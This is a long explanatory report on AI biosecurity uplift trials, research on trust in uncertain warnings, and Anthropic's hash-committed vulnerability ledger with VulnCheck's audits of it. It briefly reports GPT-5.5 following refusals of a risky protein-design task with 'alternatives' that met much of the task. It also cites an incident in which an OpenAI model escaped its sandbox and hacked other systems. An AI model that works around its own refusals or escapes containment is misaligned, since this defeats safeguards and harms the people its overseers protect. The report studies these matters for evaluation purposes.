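Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, worked on the trial and promoted it with the claim that "Years of study in biology can, in some cases, be approximated in hours". But the blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent with AI. (That is a factor of about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) The gain is large, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

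The two trials' results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could produce correct answers, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could produce working biological samples. A model can provide an answer directly, but the novice has to do the physical work. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that novices lowered performance even on the computer-based tasks.

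### Wrong advice and newer models

SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined the Active Site participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that bad advice was part of the reason novices failed. Many people had taken the Active Site result as proof that novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines one task in which people had to choose the right materials on a computer before starting the physical work.

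The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded, so the physical work seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the physical part was 41 per cent. That rate may overstate the average novice's chances, since people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory.

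Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. But better advice would not remove the physical obstacles, as more than half of those 29 people failed.

SecureBio also thinks those obstacles are smaller than people assume. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes basic laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. The Active Site trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the internet group kept cells alive. But if people can learn such skills quickly without AI, the danger from novices is greater than experts thought, and AI is responsible for less of it.

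Nobody seems to have published a physical trial of 2026 models, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. The newer evidence comes from written plans, simulations and tests. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology methods. According to *Section 2*, an outside reader's notes on the system card, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. That is a clear improvement, but several critical errors could still ruin a plan.

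*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run weeks of harmless experiments by itself in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be worrying. Two pandemic experts also tried to get ideas for new biological threats from the model and found that it "shows weakness" at this. OpenAI withheld the details because they might help an attacker, so readers can see only the experts' conclusion.

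In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. It acknowledges that existing tests may miss the failed experiments and unclear images of ordinary laboratory work.

### How SecureBio tested GPT-5.5

Outside testers can check a developer's claims before a model comes out, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. From 2 to 9 April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two early versions with the biology filter switched off. SecureBio reports that the later version scored 52.0 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any other model it had tested and any expert who had taken the test.

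Comparing models was harder on a test about especially dangerous human viruses, because some models refused to answer. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question and scored 64.7 per cent. Opus 4 did better on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90 per cent of the test.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and gets 7 of the other 10 right. It scores 7 per cent if refusals count as wrong answers and 70 per cent if they are left out. The first score is a poor measure of the model's ability, and the second may be based on only the easy questions. Stricter refusals can also make a new model seem less capable than the old one, even though an attacker who gets around them would get more correct answers from it.

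When SecureBio asked GPT-5.5 to plan a protein-design project with possible harmful uses, the model refused in every run, but it then often suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original task's requirements. Counting only the refusals would have made the model look safer than it was.

SecureBio had only a week, and its experts spent about 22 hours talking to the models. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the refusals. It also wrote the tests, so its evaluation was an independent check on OpenAI but not on the tests.

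SecureBio thought the refusals probably limited the help that novices could get, and was more concerned about experts. In 2025 the outside experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI expected it to give the most help to people who already had laboratory experience. The Active Site trial can't test that view, because it excluded people with that experience. The co-author writing for METR thinks trials with experts are essential but much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

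### No single moment of danger

The release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 led many people to ask when AI would reach a similar point in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that uplift, the help a model gives an attacker, will probably come in degrees rather than at a single clear threshold. A model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, but a biological attack needs materials, equipment and physical work, and a model might help a lot with one part and hardly at all with another. SecureBio wants governments to arrange independent testing and access controls before a crisis.

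The evidence so far fits this argument. OpenAI reached its High rating through small improvements, and in the Active Site trial AI seemed to help more with the early steps than with finishing. But SecureBio's phrase "Bio Mythos moment" suggests the sudden change that SecureBio says is unlikely, and readers may remember only the phrase.

SecureBio also combines several biology tests into one index, which has risen steadily with newer models. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could show that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, rather than just better at structured tests. Only more physical trials could show that. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the common biology benchmarks. The METR post suggests running trials about twice a year, because developers can't wait months for one before every release. Four leading models came out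 during Active Site's trial.

Even with a clear result, people would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 then rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. They thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only roughly double the risk.

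### Three headlines for one trial

Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* is an accurate but misleading headline for the Active Site trial. It covers only the task with the clearest benefit and leaves out the 55 per cent who succeeded without AI. A reader could easily think that AI had taught most of these people a skill they would otherwise have lacked. The article does mention that AI made no significant difference to the whole workflow.

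The trial found no clear benefit from AI, but it couldn't rule out a fairly large one. The headline "AI doesn't help beginners make viruses, trial finds" would therefore understate the possible benefit. It would also leave out the trial's date, so readers might apply the result to much newer models.

A fair version has to be longer:

> AI models from mid-2025 gave beginners no clear advantage in a virus-making exercise, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success

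A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent by the usual statistical standard.

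## What vague claims and false alarms do to public trust

The fair headline about the Active Site trial makes clear how much the trial left unresolved. Scientists and journalists often leave out such uncertainty, partly because they expect people to trust them less if they mention it. Two separate worries are that people stop listening after warnings that don't come true, and that exaggerated announcements lead to exaggerated news. Researchers have tested all three, though mostly with official statistics, weather warnings and health news rather than with AI.

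### Admitting uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested the first worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and in a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest saw the estimate and a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust in the number and in the people who wrote the report from 1 to 7.

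| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust with the range could be chance. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point.

In the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, which is very small, and a vague sentence lowered it by 0.55, which is moderate. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.) The range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.21 standard deviations.

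In the BBC experiment, readers randomly saw one of three versions of a real story about unemployment. Adding that the rate was between 3.7 and 4.1 per cent had no measurable effect on their trust in the figure or the statisticians. These readers were mostly men and already rated the statisticians highly, so they may have been more forgiving than the general public. But the result was similar in an online experiment about migration, a more divisive topic. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but admitting uncertainty affected both groups in the same way.

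The vague sentence may have done worse because it gave people so little information. Both ends of the unemployment range were within 5 per cent of the estimate, but someone who reads "somewhat higher or lower" can imagine a much larger error. Some of the loss of trust may therefore have been reasonable.

People's trust was also much the same whether a range was half or twice the original width, so a speaker with a very wide range should point that out. When van der Bles and colleagues added only "estimated" or "around" to a number, readers thought it was as certain as before. If Anthropic had merely called its "thousands" of serious flaws an estimate, most readers probably wouldn't have noticed.

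Other studies mostly agree about ranges. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people and found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. But in several earlier studies covered by the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 8 and 20 per cent of people thought a range made the source seem dishonest and incompetent, while between 25 and 49 per cent thought it made the source seem honest and competent.

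These experiments concern facts about the past and present, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future, such as when criminals will have a dangerous model. The vague statements they test are admissions of doubt, so they can't show how trust is affected by vague claims that sound confident, such as an announcement that a model is "a leap".

### Warnings that seem not to come true

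In the fable, a boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody comes when a real one appears. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested for the cry wolf effect by asking people to decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads. If they didn't salt the roads and it froze, they paid a large penalty. A decision aid advised them, and LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often it recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

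People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. They also did worse when false alarms were very rare, presumably because an adviser who avoids nearly all false alarms will miss some real frosts. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

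Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, studied why a probability might help. In each of 100 rounds, a player could pay a fixed cost to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. On average, paying is worthwhile when

P × 100 > cost

where P is the probability of the loss. If protection costs 75 tokens and the chance of a loss is 80 per cent, the right advice is to pay. But in one such round out of five, the loss would not have happened anyway. A player who saw only the advice "take the cost" may think the adviser got it wrong, while a player who saw "80 per cent" has less reason to.

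The results fitted this explanation. When the best choice differed from what players would normally do, probabilities worked better than flat recommendations, which were more prone to the cry-wolf effect. Recommendations worked better at keeping players to their usual choice when that was best. Giving players both captured most of the benefits.

The formula also shows that good advice can produce many false alarms. If protection costs only 25 tokens, a player should pay when the chance of a loss is 30 per cent, even though nothing will happen seven times out of ten. Installing a software patch usually costs much less than a serious break-in. A security agency that gives sensible patching advice should therefore expect to raise false alarms quite often, and its false-alarm rate alone doesn't show that it is hyping threats.

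The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms were more common, other things being equal. This suggests that people there had stopped taking shelter, but casualty records don't show what they did.

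Surveys conflict on whether false alarms affect how people respond to tornado warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe weather. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county predicted whether they had taken protective action, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the actual rate predicted neither action nor perception. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

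Lim and colleagues concluded that fears of a complacent public may be overblown. But the average false-alarm rate in their participants' counties was about 87 per cent, and for about 30 per cent of participants it was 100 per cent. So few people lived in places with accurate warnings that an effect would have been hard to detect. Lim and colleagues also count LeClerc and Joslyn among the researchers who found no effect. LeClerc and Joslyn found none from slightly reducing false alarms, but they did find one when the false-alarm rate was very high.

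People seem to tolerate many false alarms, though very frequent ones probably do some harm. Failing to warn also damages trust. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that both false alarms and missed events lowered trust in the US National Weather Service, according to Lim and colleagues. For volcanoes, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests that missed warnings are worse. People later judged that the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean was justified, although the feared disaster never came. Failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand brought lasting criticism.

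It is hard to say how far these studies apply to AI. People in tornado country hear many similar warnings from one source and soon learn whether a tornado came. AI companies give fewer warnings, about very different dangers and often without a date. The harm that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not appear, but one case is too few to compare with the false-alarm rates in these studies. The Five Eyes forecast of June 2026 was probably too vague to ever count as a false alarm.

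### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. *Climate‐Informed Early Warning Systems for Vector‐Borne Diseases*, a review of warnings about diseases spread by insects and similar carriers, describes how people doubt a warning when health workers prevent the outbreak, and may then ignore the next one.

Suppose a security agency warns that criminals will break into 10 per cent of the companies that don't install a certain patch within three months. Of 1,000 companies, 900 install it. Criminals then break into ten of the other 100, exactly as the agency forecast. But a newspaper counts the ten as 1 per cent of all 1,000 companies and accuses the agency of exaggerating tenfold.

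The comparison is imperfect because companies that ignore warnings may have poor security in other ways. Criminals might have broken into many of them even without this flaw, which would make the agency look more accurate than it was. Still, looking separately at the companies that didn't act is much better than counting all the break-ins together.

Without such a comparison, anyone who warns of a harm that never happens can say the warning prevented it. To make that claim believable, they need evidence that people took precautions and that those precautions would have stopped the harm. It also helps if the harm did occur where people took no precautions. For some dangers, no unprotected group exists for comparison. If every DNA company updates its screening software at once, nobody can observe what would have happened without the update.

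People who say that a warning was hype face the same difficulty. A quiet year after a warning is weak evidence against it if defenders spent that year fixing thousands of flaws, and stronger evidence if they did nothing.

### How exaggeration gets into the news

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerated news. To find out where the exaggeration begins, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the original scientific paper and the resulting news, 668 stories in all (*Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, 2014).

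They looked for three kinds of exaggeration in press releases: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, treating a correlation as a cause, and applying results from animals or cells to people.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the press release did | News stories containing it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
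| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Application to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration themselves, but far more often it was already in the press release. The study can't prove that press releases caused the exaggeration in news stories, since some findings may tempt everyone to exaggerate. But copying is a likely explanation, because journalists rely heavily on press releases.

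The publicity for LeClerc and Joslyn's study is a mild example. The study tested people in a road-salting exercise, but PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) opens with the claim that "the public" is more likely to trust and comply with warnings that include a probability.

For each of the three kinds of exaggeration, press releases that exaggerated were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to at least one news story. Those differences could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out an advantage of 20 points or more.

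Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested the question more directly in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases. For some releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For others, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the reported study could show cause and effect. Some releases received both suggestions, and a control group received only a trivial change of wording.

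More careful claims did not measurably reduce coverage. Whether or not the researchers had tried to correct their claims, 55 per cent of press releases made the news, though the margin of error allows for a drop of about nine percentage points. Coverage was 53 per cent with the explanatory sentence and 56 per cent without it.

The changes did less to improve the news. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the press release and in 52 per cent when they hadn't. But the two groups of press releases were not very different, because press offices could reject the suggestions and many control press releases were already careful. When Adams and colleagues grouped the press releases by their final wording, headlines matched the evidence 60 per cent of the time for careful ones and 32 per cent for the rest. Press releases were not randomly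 assigned to these groups, so this comparison shows only a correlation.

Press offices can apparently change their habits. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found less of this exaggeration after Sumner's study, though other things may have contributed.

A leading AI company probably has even less to lose from careful wording than a university does, because journalists will cover its new model anyway. Sumner and colleagues used the scientific paper as their baseline, and an AI company's technical report could serve the same purpose. Someone could check how often the announcement claims more than the report, and how often journalists claim even more, as one journalist did with Anthropic's espionage report.

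### Evidence about AI warnings

Leaders of AI companies disagree about whether their own warnings have damaged public trust. In April 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). An article in Fortune (2026) argued that Anthropic's constant talk of safety makes the whole industry seem unsafe, and pointed out that airlines learned long ago not to mention safety in their advertising. Dario Amodei disagreed in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in August. He acknowledged that the public views AI negatively, but blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades.

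Polls can't settle how vague claims and false alarms affect public trust. In September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans told the pollster Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, 64 per cent of American adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Neither pollster compared people who had heard a warning with similar people who hadn't, so these figures can't show what any announcement caused. They also measure worry rather than distrust, and a person may worry because they believe Anthropic's warnings or because they don't believe its promises.

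Nobody seems to have published an experiment on AI companies' announcements about dangerous abilities. The closest work is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

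The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. So warnings can change what people believe about AI, at least for a few minutes. But the participants read real news headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten, not company statements, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure trust in the source of a warning.

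A consultancy's focus groups addressed that question more directly, but with much weaker methods. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August. In the first, conservatives and liberals heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and hacked others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

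People plausibly find an event more convincing than the opinion of someone who sells the technology. But Engagious gave no sample size and changed other parts of the message between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference in results. Engagious was also looking for messages that would win support for regulation. The results aren't evidence that the audience became better informed, because a vivid incident can persuade people without showing how likely a catastrophe is.

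### Giving a warning that people can check

In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, the safest way to express uncertainty was to give a best estimate followed by a range. For example, using invented numbers, Anthropic might have written that Mythos Preview had found about 3,000 serious flaws (between 2,000 and 4,000), and that the range came from a sample that experts had checked. For forecasts, the laboratory studies support giving a probability together with advice.

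The speaker should also name an event and a date that would show the warning was wrong. None of these experiments tested whether doing so increases trust. But without an event and a date, nobody can tell a false alarm from a warning that hasn't come true yet. A speaker who expects people to prevent the harm should forecast what will happen to those who take no precautions.

Somebody then has to report what happened after each warning, because people misjudge how many were false alarms. In both tornado surveys, the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced was unrelated to the actual rate. Trainor and colleagues note that the National Weather Service had no regular way of telling the public that a warning had been a false alarm, or why. An AI company that issues a few major warnings a year could easily do better by listing each one with its deadline, the precautions people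 took and what happened to those who took none.

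## What can be proved without revealing the secret

A public list of warnings is only useful if its author can't rewrite an old entry to fit what happened later. A hash commitment makes such rewriting detectable, even while the entry's text stays secret. Anthropic has published thousands of these commitments for software flaws its models reported.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Anyone with the text can compute the fingerprint, but with a good hash function nobody can recover the text from the fingerprint.

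Readers can try a toy version by hand. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiply the first letter's number by 1, the second by 2 and so on, add the results and keep the last two digits. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in how a program opens files, and the secret is the word FILE:

(6 × 1) + (9 × 2) + (12 × 3) + (5 × 4) = 80

The researcher publishes "80" and keeps the word secret. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, the researcher reveals the word, and anyone can repeat the sum and get 80. If the researcher had switched the word to CODE, the sum would give 65 and everyone would notice.

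A dishonest researcher could easily cheat the toy version by switching to the word PORT, which gives 180 and so also ends in 80. Anthropic uses a real hash function, SHA-3-512, which produces fingerprints 128 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-3-512 fingerprint.

Even a perfect hash function can't protect a secret that is short enough to guess. There are only 456,976 four-letter combinations, and a computer could try them all in moments. Anthropic's sealed documents contain too much detail for anyone to guess. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), each one includes a description of the flaw, the technical details, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the demonstration code.

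When the waiting period for a flaw ends, Anthropic publishes the sealed document. A reader can run it through SHA-3-512 and compare the result with the fingerprint in Anthropic's public ledger. A single extra space would change the result, so Anthropic specifies the exact layout.

### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A match shows that the text is unchanged since Anthropic published its fingerprint. It doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, or that an AI model found it, because people can fingerprint any text, including a mistaken or made-up report.

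People can also seal 100 contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic guards against this by keeping every fingerprint in the ledger and marking dropped findings as withdrawn. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders see only the fingerprint and a date, and never learn what was wrong.

The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic says on its dashboard that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint or first listed it. The ledger opened on 22 May 2026 and was not updated for about three months, so a fingerprint dated June may not have been public until around the end of August. An outsider can be sure only that the text existed by the day someone outside Anthropic saw or copied its fingerprint.

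Once Anthropic reveals a flaw, readers can check much more than the fingerprint. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* describes a flaw in a JavaScript cryptography library, which based its secret keys on an ordinary random number generator not meant for secrets. The page identifies the file and lines of code responsible, so a programmer can judge whether the flaw is real. Readers still have to take Anthropic's word for how much of the work Claude did.

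### The ledger on 2 November 2026

Anthropic's dashboard gives running totals for the open-source software it has scanned with Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings | Share | Who can check the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 | – | Only Anthropic |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates | Anthropic and the six firms it engaged |
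| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed | Anthropic and the firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates | Each maintainer, for its own software |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported | Anyone, but only for flaws that are already public |

Outsiders can verify some of the individual flaws near the bottom of the table, but none of the totals at the top. The dashboard reports 230 CVE records for these findings but lists fewer than 100 of them, because the others are still in their waiting period or not yet published.

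The outside firms checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63 per cent, straight to maintainers, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. So most of the reports are not among the 6,009 confirmed findings, and some may be false alarms. This also means that a group in the table is not always part of the one above it.

The 94.2 per cent is the true positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that reviewers confirm as real. Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the reviewed ones aren't a random sample, and the rate can't be used to infer that about 35,800 of all 37,966 candidates are real flaws. Anthropic also counts a finding as a true positive if somebody had already reported the same bug, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, say, an attacker could never reach that code. The rate therefore doesn't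 measure how many new and useful discoveries Claude made. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

### The "more than ten thousand" of May

A different total made headlines. On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. That total includes flaws the partners found in their own private software, such as 400 at the internet company Cloudflare. Those flaws don't appear in the ledger, so outsiders have nothing to check them against.

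Anthropic gave separate figures for open-source software. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers examined 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were both real and high or critical. Those 1,094 were 62.4 per cent of the candidates examined, so Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would turn out to be real and that severe. The estimate is sensible, and Anthropic showed its calculation, which it could not do for its partners' findings.

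Journalists mixed up the two sets of figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* wrongly placed all ten thousand in open-source projects and added that only 97 had patches, which implies that about 1 per cent were patched. The 97 patches were for the 1,596 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by then, so the share was 6 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the partners' flaws had patches.

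### VulnCheck's audits

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has compared Anthropic's totals with its ledger three times. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it gains attention from a dispute about whose data are reliable. That is a reason to check its sums, which anyone can do because the figures are public.

| | June | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
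| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| True positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |

In June, Garrity pointed out that Anthropic had announced 88 public advisories but listed only 27 fixed flaws. The ledger also left out CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had used to introduce Mythos Preview in April, though the dashboard now lists it.

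By September there were more mismatches. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 70 CVEs in one of Anthropic's lists and 82 in another. The same two lists had 49 and 77 GitHub advisories, which are a similar kind of public notice. He suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it carefully enough. The mismatches are errors or gaps in the record, but they don't show that the flaws were invented.

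The gap between 629 patches and 217 "fixed" flaws may be partly due to different definitions. KIberblick is a small German site that runs its own AI search for flaws. Its article *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied to Anthropic. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" but not "fixed", so readers can't tell what the smaller number leaves out.

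VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 15 more flaws were fixed between September and November, and calls the overall result a "staggering failure". The dashboard shows 208 more fixed in the same period. VulnCheck should have given both numbers, and Anthropic should explain the difference.

Anthropic labels a finding "duplicate" when it matches another of its own findings, and "withdrawn" when the flaw was already known elsewhere. VulnCheck also misread the duplicates, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic delayed acting on them.

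The duplicates are still embarrassing for Anthropic. They make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and maintainers had received many of them as separate reports. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In November it lowered the total to 3,225, mainly because it had stopped counting duplicates. Anthropic had been overstating the number of reports until then, and it published the correction itself.

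In a smaller error, Poireault's article describes 5,276 ledger entries as validated, unique vulnerabilities. That count excludes only duplicates and withdrawn entries, and many of the remaining entries never had an outside review.

### Does the true positive rate hold up?

VulnCheck doubts the true positive rate because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones (247 versus 202 in September). That comparison is weak evidence about accuracy, since most of the other entries had not yet been patched.

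A fairer test compares the withdrawn entries with the whole ledger. In September Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of 2,736 entries, or 9 per cent. If all 245 had been false alarms, about 91 per cent of the entries would have been real, almost exactly the rate Anthropic claimed. But some were not false alarms, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the text, which then needs a new fingerprint.

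This doesn't confirm the rate either, because the ledger and the rate cover different findings. The ledger includes thousands that no firm reviewed and omits some that the firms rejected. To test the rate properly, someone independent would have to draw and re-examine a random sample of the reviewed findings.

VulnCheck also cites curl, whose developers accepted few of the flaws that Anthropic's scanner reported in November. The outside firms hadn't reviewed those reports, so the low acceptance rate isn't evidence about the firms' accuracy. Most of the reports described real bugs that curl's team didn't consider vulnerabilities, so the rate depends heavily on how a vulnerability is defined.

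### Severity depends on who is asked

Garrity's most useful finding is that Claude often rated flaws as more severe than the software's maintainers did. In September he looked at the flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. So at least 44 per cent of the flaws that Claude considered serious got a lower rating from the maintainers, who know the software best.

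The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often. They gave exactly the same rating to 88 per cent of 1,868 findings in the November ledger, but agreed with only 170 of the 302 that Claude rated critical.

The 88 per cent figure probably overstates how well Claude judges severity. It covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to those that reviewers consider serious. Findings that reviewers marked down are therefore less likely to be included. In the May figures, which didn't have this problem, reviewers judged only 69 per cent of the real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical to be that severe.

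Maintainers aren't neutral either, since a critical flaw reflects badly on their work. Their ratings exist only for some flaws, usually those with a published advisory, and Garrity did not say how many he compared. Anthropic explains that maintainers often have rules for their own project that Claude can't see. Garrity suggests publishing the separate scores behind each rating, such as how easily an attacker could reach the flaw. Readers could then see where Claude and the maintainers disagree, and once a flaw is patched, the scores would reveal little that attackers couldn't already work out.

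Garrity has also compiled a count that doesn't depend on Anthropic's ledger. In April VulnCheck found 40 CVEs that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which was explicitly attributed to Glasswing. By 9 November it had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic through public records, about 0.5 per cent of the year's CVEs and nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck searches more widely, so the two counts needn't match, but the difference suggests the dashboard doesn't include everything Anthropic has found.

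These audits were possible because Anthropic published its figures in enough detail for a critic to find the mistakes. Schneier's complaint that the company just asks for trust therefore applies less to the ledger than to the April announcement. It still applies to the partners' findings and to the tens of thousands of candidates that no outside firm has reviewed.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 Anthropic made a claim that anyone with a computer could check the same day. It was about a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that websites and other systems use for digital signatures. The US standards agency NIST published the curves in 2000. Each depends on a "seed", an apparently random number. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had searched for seeds that produced a secretly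 weak curve.

The favourite theory was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds for NIST's elliptic curves by hashing a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes one recollection of the joke as something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning that theory, and Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes.

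The seeds actually came from an ordinary random number generator, drand48, which someone had started with the time on the computer's clock. The program took the generator's output 20 bytes at a time, tried each block as a seed and rejected those that didn't give a suitable curve.

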